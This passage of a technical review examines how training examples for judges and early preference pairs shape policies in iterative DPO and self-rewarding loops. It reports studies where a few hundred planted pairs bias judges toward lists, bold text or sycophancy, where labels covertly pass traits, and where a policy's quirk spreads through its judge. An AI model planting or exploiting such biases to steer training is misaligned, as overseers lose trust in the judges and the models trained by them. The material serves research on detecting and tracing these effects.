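$$\Delta\theta \approx H_\theta^{-1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\beta\,p(1-p)\,\delta\,(\nabla_\phi g)^\top\right]\frac{1}{n}H_\phi^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\phi)$$

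The part on the right is the change in the judge. The bracketed term converts it into a change in the policy's training gradient, and $H_\theta^{-1}$ converts that into a change in the policy. A developer would need gradients from both models and the Hessian of each loss, or approximations to them.

In Chen, Si and colleagues' harder case, the second stage continues training the pretrained weights, so the first stage supplies only their starting values. They point out that if the second loss is strongly convex, training ends in the same place wherever it starts, and the first stage has no influence. They solve this by adding a small penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. The judge's labels don't raise this difficulty because they determine where the optimum is, so a policy would still depend on its judge even if its starting weights had no effect on the result.

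*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the harder case to language models with up to 3 billion parameters. In two pairs of models, fine-tuning had changed the weights by no more than 8 per cent of their overall size, which supports the assumption that they stay close to their starting values. Provided that the damping was light, the two-stage score was better than a one-stage influence function at finding the sentences that state a fact the model had been asked about, though retrieval was still far from perfect.

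To save time, Bao and colleagues score only documents whose meaning resembles the query. Applying this filter to a judge's training examples could miss influential ones. A pair about recipes that rewards a bulleted list could affect how the policy formats an answer about tax law, but the filter would exclude it because the topics differ.

Definite labels cause a more basic problem. Most iterative DPO uses them, and they set $p$ to 0 or 1, so $p(1-p)$ is zero. The bracket then vanishes, and the formula gives every one of the judge's training examples a score of zero. For a single label this is usually correct, because removing one example rarely changes which response scores higher. But it can be wrong for a whole round. If 400 of 20,000 pairs have score gaps spread evenly within 0.05 of zero, moving every gap by 0.001 in the same direction would switch about four labels.

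One workaround is to assume that the judge labels at random and use $\sigma(g)$ for $p$. This sensibly gives near-ties most of the weight, but the formula then describes a slightly different loop from the one that was run. Another is to retrain the judge without a suspect group of examples, relabel the saved responses and count the changes. This also requires the discarded responses, because the most likely change is that a close runner-up becomes the chosen response.

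### Finding the examples that biased a judge

Influence functions do reasonably well on the first link. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took sets of 15,000 human-labelled pairs, switched some labels to create a known bias, and trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on the results. They switched 6.56 per cent of the labels in one set to favour longer responses, and 4.17 per cent in another to favour sycophantic ones. They then scored each training pair by its influence on the judge's loss on clean validation pairs, in which the better response was concise or free of flattery.

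The approach ranked a randomly chosen biased pair above a randomly chosen clean one 80 per cent of the time for length and 71 per cent for sycophancy, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Other scoring methods did so about 60 per cent of the time. The approach also found errors that nobody had planted. Human reviewers disagreed with the original label on 47 of the 100 pairs it ranked most harmful, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

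As few as 50 validation pairs were enough, but taking them from a different dataset lowered the figure from 80 per cent to 62. Someone therefore has to suspect a particular bias before looking for its source. Min and colleagues also don't train a policy with the reward model, so their results don't cover the other two links.

### A few hundred pairs about lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced a bias from a judge's training data to the policy. They first tested existing judges on pairs of responses identical except for one kind of formatting. An unbiased judge should prefer each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the version with a list in about 76 per cent. For FsfairX, a reward model by Dong and colleagues, the figures were 95.5 and 68.5 per cent.

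The researchers then trained their own reward models on UltraFeedback pairs from which they had removed the format in question. They added small numbers of pairs to this baseline, with the format in the chosen response but not in the rejected one.

| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
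| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | Not reported |

The base dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 per cent is no more than about 500 pairs. For lists, the first fifth of those pairs produced 20.5 of the 26.5 percentage points. Removing any one of them would presumably change almost nothing, although together they created the bias. For bold text, by contrast, most of the rise came between 0.35 and 0.7 per cent. In both cases, a pair's effect depends on how many similar pairs are present, so adding up individual influence scores could badly misjudge the group's effect.

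The baseline model's mild preference for bold text is also hard to attribute, because its preference data contained no bold text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines an earlier possible source of bias, the pretrained model from which developers build a judge. Tracing a preference back to that model would add another step to the attribution.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used a lot of bold text and lists, and ordinary DPO on its own responses increased both, even when the baseline reward model supplied the labels. For the iterative test, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues chose a starting model that used much less of both, and a reward model trained on data in which 0.7 per cent of pairs favoured bold text and 1.4 per cent favoured lists. They compared one run of offline DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds of iterative DPO on 20,000 each, so that both used the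 reward model equally often.

After one round on 20,000 pairs, the iterative model was about as biased as the offline model was after 60,000, and later rounds made it much more biased. The first round is essentially offline DPO with a third of the data, which suggests that extra pairs from the same starting model added little formatting bias. New responses from an already biased model increased it more. PPO, which also trains on new responses, ended up more biased than offline DPO as well.

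The iterative runs also replaced the reference model each round, so fresh responses may not be the whole explanation. In theory, three such rounds have the same effect as using a third of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This weaker penalty alone could have let the policy move further towards the responses the judge favours. A run that kept the original reference model would help separate the two explanations.

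To reduce a reward model's format bias, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from an unfiltered dataset, which left them with 43 per cent of the data. The model's format preferences fell to around 50 per cent, but its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons dropped from 71.4 to 64.4 per cent. Training the model to score quality and format separately reduced the bias almost as much, with an accuracy of 72.8 per cent. Even when an attribution method identifies the right examples, deleting them may not be the best response.

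### What labels can do alone

In the list experiments, the responses changed along with the labels from the second round onwards. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, show the labels' effect on the policy more clearly because they kept the responses fixed. They took five existing responses to each of 60,000 prompts, labelled them with different versions of a judge, and trained a policy with DPO on the best and worst response to each prompt.

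With labels from FsfairX, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 49.7 per cent of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. Subtracting a small length penalty from the judge's scores made the trained policy's answers 21 per cent shorter and reduced the win rate to 46.9 per cent. Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds the neurons in the judge whose activity tracks features such as length or bold text, and holds them at typical values. It changed less than 2 per cent of the neurons and raised the win rate to 51.2 per cent, with hardly any change in answer length. The pool of responses stayed the same, so these differences came from the pairs that the labels selected.

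Labels can also pass on traits that are invisible in the responses. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a model write five continuations for each of many number sequences. The judge was a copy of the same model instructed to love a certain animal. The researchers measured how much more likely that instruction made each continuation, then labelled the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. After DPO on these pairs, the model that wrote the continuations was more likely to name cats or lions as its favourite animal, and swapping the labels had the opposite effect. The results for pandas were weak.

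An investigator who read the top-ranked pairs from this experiment would see only numbers. The trait came from the judge's instruction, which isn't a training example. The paper counts the label as one bit of information per pair, though choosing a best and worst from five has 20 possible outcomes, or a little over four bits.

In a second round of DPO, the effect, measured as the difference between normal and swapped training, fell from 13.3 to 8.2 for cats on the paper's scale, from 13.2 to 9.6 for lions and from 1.4 to 0.2 for pandas. It grew for all three animals with supervised fine-tuning, so the paper's statement that traits strengthen over rounds fits those runs better. The effect was also weaker and less consistent when the judge stated a choice between two responses, as most language-model judges do. DICE may be more exposed to the effect because its judge also scores responses by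 the difference in log-probability between two versions of a model.

### A bias that the judge doesn't share

The source of a preference may not be in the judge. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model whose better responses tended to contain the word "AI" and whose worse ones didn't. The judge, GPT-4.1, had no preference for the word. It ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses became a preference pair.

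Given two otherwise similar responses, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time. Yet in 41.2 per cent of the preference pairs only the chosen response contained the word, and in 0.12 per cent only the rejected one did. Human annotators produced a similar imbalance, at 36.1 and 1.3 per cent. DPO on these pairs raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 0.19 to 1.00, and so did PPO with a reward model trained on them.

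That reward model acquired the bias, preferring the version with "AI" in 76.9 per cent of matched pairs, whereas GPT-4.1 preferred the version without it. The policy influenced the judge because the judge was trained on the policy's responses. The bias then passed to other models. In a Qwen model whose own answers showed no link between the word and quality, PPO with reward models trained on the same preference data raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent. In a similar Llama model, the share rose from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent.

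The word became more common even when the judge wasn't retrained on the policy's output. Hahm and colleagues also tried four independent reward models that preferred responses without the word. They sampled up to 16 responses from the original model and kept the one with the highest reward, without training the policy further. The word still became more common as the number of samples grew, because the better responses contained it.

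This result is more troubling for attribution than the list experiments. Tracing the word "AI" back would lead to the examples that trained the judge to favour helpful answers. Those examples did influence the word, because a judge that did not reward quality would not have spread it, but deleting them would be absurd. The link between the word and quality in the policy's responses needs to change instead. When the researchers reduced that link to almost nothing, selecting the best of 16 responses no longer made the word more common. With a weak link, selection still tripled the word's rate, from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent.

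Hahm and colleagues set up the correlation deliberately and leave open whether ordinary training produces anything similar. Milder versions seem plausible. If a model's most careful answers also tend to use bold headings, a judge that selects only for care will still make headings more common.

They also tested whether repeated rounds would correct the problem. The first of five iterations used only the original 5,120 pairs. Before each of the other four, they took the best policy from the previous iteration, collected rankings of its responses to 2,560 new prompts, and added the resulting pairs to the existing data. They then trained a new reward model on all the pairs and restarted policy training from the initial model.

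| Iteration | Pairs in total | Only the chosen response has "AI" | Both responses have "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 41.2% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 7,680 | 28.5% | 34.4% |
| 3 | 10,240 | 22.5% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 18.3% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 15,360 | 16.9% | 64.5% |

The word "AI" spread as quickly in the second and third iterations as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and its rise mostly stopped in the fifth. By then nearly all the new responses contained the word. Most new pairs had it in both responses, so the reward model had to learn from other differences.

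Later rounds diluted the bias but didn't remove its source, because the original pairs were still in the data. The number of pairs in which only the chosen response had the word rose from about 2,110 to 2,590, while the dataset tripled in size. The policy's win rate also rose more slowly in the fifth iteration, so the later rounds weakened the training signal for quality too. Every policy started from the initial model, so the test doesn't show whether a policy that already used the word everywhere would have stopped.

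### Fixed, retrained and self-judges

A fixed reward model with published training data is the easiest judge to trace. Its weights never change, so one estimate of each example's effect on the judge works for every round, and only the later steps need recalculating. Outside developers can't see the training examples of a commercial model such as GPT-4.1, so they have to start tracing from its labels.

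If developers retrain the judge each round, the choice of data determines whether its original examples remain traceable. Wolf and colleagues compared training each new reward model on all the preference data so far, on the latest round's data alone, and on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Using all the data gave the best policies. It also makes attribution easiest, because a round-one example still has a gradient in the fourth judge, although it is now one of about 4,000 examples instead of 1,000.

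If the judge is trained only on the latest data, the original examples drop out of its training set after the first round. They can still matter, because they shaped the policy that wrote the newer responses, but an influence function computed for the fourth judge doesn't score them. Wolf and colleagues restarted the reward model from the same checkpoint each time, so its weights carried nothing forward either. They also tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, which would give the first judge a quarter of the weight in round four.

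| Judge | How its original examples reach a later round | What remains traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with open data | The same judge labels every batch | Each example's effect on the judge, from one calculation |
| Fixed, with private data | The same judge labels every batch | Only the effect of the labels |
| Retrained on all data | Through each new judge and through the responses | The direct effect on each judge, recalculated every round |
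| Retrained on the latest data | Only through the responses | No direct effect after the first judge |
| The policy itself | Through weights that both write and judge | The combined effect, but hardly the judge's share |

The labelling, sampling and optimization effects of a training example are hardest to separate in self-rewarding training, where the policy scores its own responses. A seed example of good judging changes the same weights that write the next batch, so all three effects begin with one change. A developer could still estimate the labelling effect by having the original and altered models judge the same saved responses, but that leaves out what happens when each model judges its own.

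In DICE, an early example can stop affecting the judge while still affecting the policy. Suppose an early pair raised Canberra's log-probability relative to Sydney's by 0.5 in both of the policies that the judge compares. The two increases cancel, so the pair doesn't change the judge's scores, even though the policy still favours Canberra because of it.

### Do models favour their own responses?

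A self-judge might also add a bias that no particular example taught it. Several studies report *self-preference*, in which a language model rates its own responses more highly than they deserve. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that this bias is hard to identify because a model's own responses may really be better.

Much of the evidence that judges prefer their own responses looks weaker after a fair comparison. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four prominent studies and estimated how the judges would behave on similar comparisons that included none of their own responses. Ordinary uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

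Some self-preference seems to remain. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared responses that were similarly predictable to the judge, in case judges just favor familiar text. On its measure, values above 1 indicate self-preference. Among the most predictable responses, the value was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one. On the coding benchmark, it reached 1.88 for responses that the judge identified as its own.

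These studies compare responses from different models, whereas in self-rewarding training both responses usually come from the same policy. If the judge gave all of that policy's responses the same bonus, the bonus would cancel when the judge compared two of them, just as $Z(x)$ cancels in the DPO loss. The bias would still matter if the judge favoured the more typical of two responses, because each round would then make typical responses more common.

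The cancellation also fails when the responses come from different versions of the model. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Temporal Self-Rewarding* method, for example, the current policy judges its own responses alongside some from the initial model. Any preference the policy has for its own style would help the newer responses win. That would push training in the same direction as Roe and colleagues' loop, where the newest model's response always won.

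## Does the starting model stop mattering after enough rounds?

When a model judges its own outputs, its first judgements depend on its starting weights. If that dependence fades after a few rounds, anyone tracing the final model's behaviour can ignore most of what came before. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* seems to support this, proving that the effect of a weakness in the starting model shrinks exponentially over rounds of self-rewarding training. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a model trained repeatedly on its own output amplifies the biases it began with.

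The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns how confident the final model is, while the argument about bias concerns which answers it becomes confident in.

### A theorem about confidence

The theorem assumes a very simple judge that rewards each response with its log-probability under the current policy, $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. Each round uses $n$ pairs of responses, with the old policy as the reference model.

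The paper measures a policy's lack of confidence by its *condition number*:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the most likely response to prompt $x$. If a policy gives this response a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, its condition number is 2. The number can be much larger when responses are long. If the most likely response has 20 words and the policy gives each word a probability of at most 0.5, the condition number is at least $2^{20}$, or about a million.

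With a start that weak, one round may not be enough. The paper constructs problems on which no method can reliably produce a confident policy in a single round unless $n$ is large compared with $\kappa_0$. Repeating the round helps. After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the policy gives its favourite response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, with high probability, at most about

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{where} \quad A = \sqrt{\frac{1}{c}}, \quad B_T = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{cn})^{T-1}}}$$

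This leaves out logarithmic factors. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy assigns to its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely and second most likely responses. The starting condition number $\kappa_0$ appears only in $B_T$, which shrinks every round. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.25$ and $\kappa_0 = 1{,}000{,}000$, $B_T$ is 1,000 after one round, 20 after three and 0.4 after five, while $A$ stays at 2.

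That example uses $c$ only for the rounds after the start. The paper's definition of $c$ also includes the starting policy, which makes the theorem much weaker. No starting favourite can then have a probability below $c$, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and the term that fades is never larger than the term that stays. The whole limit therefore can't fall by more than half, however many rounds there are, and a diffuse starting policy keeps it high by making $c$ small.

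The proof also assumes that the set of available policies includes the exact optimum of each round and that the penalty for moving away from the old policy is weak. It covers finite sets of policies and simple log-linear policies, but not Transformers, the networks used in current language models.

The theorem does not require the favourite response to be good. It applies equally to a model that answers "Sydney" with a probability of 0.999 and to one that answers "Canberra" with the same probability.

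### The initial favourite wins

A short calculation shows how confidence can stop depending on the start while the answer still does. It is an illustration, and it assumes unlimited data and perfect training. Let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty for leaving the old policy, as in the DPO loss, so a larger $\beta$ means smaller changes. (The paper's notation isn't consistent. Its stated objective multiplies the penalty by $1/\beta$, while its loss and its proof use $\beta$ as the weight.) The best new policy is the old one times $\exp(r_t/\beta)$, and with this reward that becomes

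$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t \exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_t}{\beta}\right) = \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_T \propto \pi_0^{\,(1+1/\beta)^T}$$

At $\beta = 1$, each round squares every probability and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with starting probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The last two columns show a small early change in the log-odds between them as a multiple of its original size.

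| Rounds | Favourite | Runner-up | Condition number | Early change, in log-odds | Early change, in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 1.82 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 1.67 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.309 | 1.45 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 1.20 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 1.04 | 16 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 32 | 0.2 |

The condition number approaches 1 from any start except an exact tie, so the starting model's initial confidence stops mattering after enough rounds. But swapping the two responses' starting probabilities would make the other response win, even though the condition numbers would be identical.

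The theorem makes this even more abrupt by requiring a weak penalty, with $\beta$ no more than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $n = 10{,}000$ pairs and $\beta = 0.01$, the exponent for a single round is 101, and perfect training would turn odds of 55 to 45 into more than 600 million to one. The extra rounds therefore seem to be needed to overcome sampling error, since the exact update would make the model confident almost at once. The calculation doesn't support the paper's description of its result as a safeguard against a flawed starting model amplifying its own biases, because the model becomes confident through that same amplification.

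The favourite is also a particular string of words, which may not express the model's most common answer. Suppose the model names Canberra in two wordings, each with a probability of 0.3, and Sydney in one wording with a probability of 0.4. Canberra starts with 60 per cent of the probability, but after three rounds at $\beta = 1$ Sydney has 83 per cent, because squaring the probabilities each round favours the single most likely response. An early pair that taught the model a second way to say "Canberra" could therefore have led it to the wrong answer by splitting Canberra's probability between two wordings.

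How fast an early lead grows depends on the judge. In DICE, an idealized round repeats the previous round's changes, so the lead in log-odds grows by the same amount each round instead of doubling.

### Small effects and sudden reversals

The last column of the table shows why early influence can be hard to measure in self-rewarding training. An early pair's effect on probability grows to 4.5 times its original size by round three, then almost disappears by round five. Its effect on the log-odds is by then 32 times its original size, but the model already favours one response so strongly that even this larger effect barely changes the probability.

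When two responses start out almost equally likely, a single preference pair can determine which one the model ends up giving. Suppose the pair raised one response's starting probability from 0.49 to 0.51. After five rounds, that response has a probability of 0.78 with the pair and 0.22 without it. After eight rounds, the probabilities are nearly 1 and nearly 0. An influence function would miss this effect because it extrapolates from the slope at the end of training, where the probability has levelled off. It would predict that deleting the pair lowers the probability by less than 0.1 percentage points.

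A behaviour averaged over many prompts responds more steadily, because only some of the prompts are near a tie. Suppose the starting log-odds for flattery are spread evenly between −2 and 2 across prompts, and an early pair adds 0.1 to all of them. At first, this raises the average flattery rate by 1.9 percentage points. After many rounds, nearly every prompt gets flattery either always or never, and the pair has changed the outcome on 2.5 per cent of them. The average effect is similar, but it now comes from complete reversals on a few prompts.

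### Sharpening in real models

The starting model continued to matter in experiments with self-generated rewards on reasoning problems. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied reinforcement learning in which a model earns reward for confidence or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. They found that these methods sharpen the model's initial distribution, which helps when its confident answers tend to be right. Performance rose and then fell with every method they tried, and the starting model affected the timing of the fall more than engineering choices did. They did not study general self-rewarding training, so their results apply to DPO only by analogy.

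*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) looked at why performance falls. With majority-vote labels, the share of correct labels declined steadily before the collapse, as the model kept reinforcing its mistakes. Hiding the wrong labels stabilized training. Because this requires knowing the right answers, it helps diagnose the collapse but isn't much use for preventing it.

In the most extreme failures, a model gives the same answer to every problem. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains these failures by the weights that problems share, because sharpening each problem separately doesn't account for them. With $N$ problems, each gets about $1/N$ of the training, so the answer the model already favours for that problem gains probability slowly. A shared habit, such as a tendency to answer with a particular number, is reinforced by all $N$ problems at once. In the basic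 model, with three sampled answers per problem, the habit can grow only while the probabilities of the favoured answers are below about 0.79. Adding problems slows the sharpening, which gives the habit more time to take over.

In this model, the starting policy's confidence has a permanent effect. By Ding's formula, other things being equal, training can include about ten times as many problems before it collapses if the favourites start at 0.70 rather than 0.55. Above 0.79, a small shared habit dies out regardless of the number of problems. The calculation for a single prompt did not show this effect because it had no shared weights. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, but predictions from the initial network underestimated how often collapse would happen.

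If the problems start out evenly divided between answers, chance in the sampling can determine which answer becomes dominant. No training example is then responsible for that particular answer, although the data that left the model uncertain made it susceptible to chance.

### A chain of learners with the same prior

Ren and colleagues base their argument on iterated learning, a theory of how languages and other traditions change as people pass them on. Each learner sees examples produced by the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about the rule behind them, and produces examples for the next. All the learners share a *prior*, their beliefs before seeing any examples. Griffiths and Kalish proved that such a chain converges to the prior, as *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) recounts.

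Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, have prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each learner sees a single example, which points to the previous learner's hypothesis 80 per cent of the time, and then picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated beliefs. If the first learner holds A, the second holds A with a probability of 0.74. If the first learner holds B, the second holds A with a probability of 0.39. The difference, 0.35, measures the first learner's influence after one step. It falls to 0.04 after three steps, and from then on about 60 per cent of learners hold A, whichever hypothesis the first one held.

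In Ren and colleagues' version, each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis instead of picking one at random. They prove that the chain settles on a peak of the prior, such as its most probable hypothesis. If the loop also filters the examples, the chain settles on a peak among the hypotheses that pass the filter. The proof draws on a parallel with an averaging algorithm, and the chain can behave differently when samples are small and noisy. In the example above, a learner that always adopted the more probable hypothesis would choose whichever one its single example favoured, so the chain would keep switching between A and B.

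These learners correspond to restarted training, with the starting weights as the prior. So a preference pair used only in round one can lose its influence while the data that produced the starting weights keep theirs indefinitely. When the prior has several peaks, early data may still determine which one the chain reaches.

Ren and colleagues had a language model repeatedly write new acronyms after reading its previous batch, without changing its weights. Models tend to prefer common words, and when 20 to 50 per cent of the acronyms in the first batch were common words, the share rose to between 93 and 98 per cent. When the share started at 10 per cent, it reached only 44 per cent on average, so the first batch still mattered. Passing on only the uncommon acronyms held the share to between 22 and 50 per cent.

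In a longer chain with weight updates, Guo, Wu and Yiu fine-tuned the same base model in each of ten generations on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation's model. One of their measures was how systematically the form of sentences matched their meaning. When the chain began with ordinary text, the score peaked at 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Starting with artificially regular text gave scores of 0.54 and 0.33 in the same generations. The gap shrank from 0.07 to 0.02, as the theory predicts for early data, but both chains were also deteriorating. Keeping the 70 per cent of passages that did best on tests of communication sustained the score, while keeping a random 70 per cent did not.

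The evidence for DPO itself is thinner. Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with online DPO. Its responses became much longer than those from ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, and telling the judge to prefer concise answers restrained the growth. They interpret this as the model amplifying its own bias towards length, but the judge may also have favoured long answers, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Online DPO also carries its weights forward, so its learners don't share a prior. This may make early influence last longer than the theory predicts, as it did for some traits in the continual DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues.

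### A judge whose preferences stay fixed

With an independent judge, the starting favourite no longer wins automatically. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which a model produces $K$ outputs, a person picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the chosen outputs. The person picks each output with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. If $K$ is very large and training is perfect, $t$ rounds give

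$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\,r(x)}$$

Iterative DPO with a fixed judge and a refreshed reference model has the same kind of formula but, unlike this loop, also learns from rejected responses.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises every round until all outputs have the highest available reward and the variance of $e^{r}$ is zero. Each round's gain is at least proportional to the current variance, so the guaranteed gain is largest when outputs differ most in reward. The variance can grow before it falls to zero. For example, if flattery starts at 10 per cent of outputs and its odds double each round, it reaches 47 per cent after three rounds, where the variance is close to its maximum.

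The starting model still matters, because the loop converges to that model's distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Suppose the judge scores two wordings of the Canberra answer equally, and the starting model writes one of them three times as often as the other. The ratio stays at three to one in every round. An early preference pair that changed this ratio keeps its full effect on the log-odds, while one that made "Sydney" slightly more likely loses its effect on the final answers. The starting model also limits the highest reward the loop can reach, because the loop can't select a response that the model never produces. An early pair that made an excellent response possible could therefore matter more than any later pair.

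Judges can also strengthen differences they aren't meant to reward. In an experiment with small images of ten kinds of object, Ferbach and colleagues kept about one generated image in 20 each round, favouring those a classifier identified confidently. The reward wasn't designed to favour any kind of object, but the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, and the mix became steadily more uneven. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose.

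In theory, real data help because they pull the model back towards a fixed distribution each round, so selection can't compound without limit. Ferbach and colleagues guarantee that the model stays close to the real data only when selected samples make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of candidates per prompt. With 16 candidates, as in the recipe by Dong and colleagues, the limit would be about 6 per cent. The image experiment was stable with a much larger share of selected samples, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

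In self-rewarding training, the judge's preferences change as the policy changes. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a similar case, in which people gradually come to prefer what a model shows them. Without real data, the model and its users can settle permanently on any single output if both start close enough to it. With enough real data, the model and the preferences converge to the same outcome wherever they start.

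Their image experiment broadly matched this. When users began with a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats shifted the images towards cats. With 90 per cent real data, both runs stayed close to an even mix. But the two runs used the same starting image model, and the preferences adapted by only 1 per cent per round. The experiment therefore shows that the judge's initial preferences matter, but provides little evidence about the effect of the starting model or of fast feedback between the model and the judge.

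The mathematical guarantee is also far from practical use. At the strength of preference in that experiment, Wei and colleagues' condition would allow only about one synthetic image in ten billion. Even if users chose almost at random, more than five-sixths of the data would have to be real. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

### When retraining reaches a stable point

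Convergence to a single outcome is the case that matters most for tracing early data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it itself produces, so that retraining returns the same model. They prove that one retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

$$q = \varepsilon\,\frac{b}{a}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data move when the model changes, $b$ limits how abruptly the loss gradient can change, and $a$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If $q$ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and repeated retraining reaches it from any starting model.

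Two runs that differ only in one early pair then converge to the same model. At $q = 0.5$, at most 3 per cent of the original difference remains after five rounds. The pair's effect through regenerated data disappears, and no attribution method could recover it from the final model. Someone investigating that model should look at what affects every round, such as the judge, the prompts and any human-labelled pairs that the loop replays.

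Recurring influences build up towards a limit instead. In the coin example, the stable value is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a permanent increase of 0.01 in $\mu$ raises the stable value by about 0.014.

Self-rewarding with log-probabilities violates the condition. At $\beta = 1$, each round doubles the difference in log-odds between two policies instead of shrinking it. Complete certainty about any one response is a stable point, and the policy approaches certainty about whichever response the starting model favoured most. An exact tie also persists, but the slightest change upsets it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves contraction of the condition number, which is the same for all policies that are certain of one response.

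A loop can also fail to settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is always 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. An early training example that moved the first prediction from 0.49 to 0.51 would flip every later prediction, so its measured effect would change sign each round.

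Even when a stable point exists, a loop with limited data only gets close to it. The number of samples that Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data, so the guarantee is unusable for text. In any case, the remaining effect of an early preference pair would soon be smaller than the random variation between rounds.

Models also take longer to settle down when they learn from one another, as they would if a developer trained a policy and a separate judge on each other's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to two models. If each has a $q$ of 0.2, the paper's theorem guarantees only that differences shrink to 75 per cent of their size each round, whereas with either model alone they would shrink to 20 per cent. After five rounds, up to 24 per cent of an early difference could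 remain, compared with 0.03 per cent for a single model. The paper also shows that using more human-selected data for one model can affect the other in a way that leaves the first less aligned with its own users' preferences.

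## How can a claim about influence over several rounds be tested?

The direct test of whether a particular early pair still matters after four rounds is to run the loop again without it. Theory can't be used to predict this, because the answer depends on what the model writes, how the judge labels it and how strongly each round of training updates the model.

### Three versions of the same run

The experiment has three arms. The *unaltered* arm is the original loop. In the *frozen* arm, the developer removes the suspect pairs from round one but trains every later round on the pairs from the unaltered arm. In the *regenerated* arm, the developer removes the same pairs, and the altered model then writes its own responses for the judge to label.

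The toy model of flattery illustrates what the comparisons measure. Suppose $k = 4$ and the model flattered in 10 per cent of its responses before an early pair raised the log-odds of flattery by 0.1. Three rounds later, the flattery rate is 38.4 per cent in the unaltered arm, 36.1 per cent in the frozen arm and 32.9 per cent in the regenerated arm.

| Comparison | Change in flattery | What it measures |
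|---|---|---|
| Frozen minus unaltered | −2.3 points | The frozen-data effect, which travels through the weights and, if the loop refreshes it, the reference model |
| Regenerated minus unaltered | −5.5 points | The regenerated-data effect, by every route |
| Regenerated minus frozen | −3.2 points | What the new responses and labels add, including their later effects on the weights |

Extra arms can split these effects further. In a self-rewarding loop, the altered model could write the responses while the original run's saved judges label them, which excludes the labelling effect. Giving the frozen arm the original run's saved reference models would exclude the reference effect.

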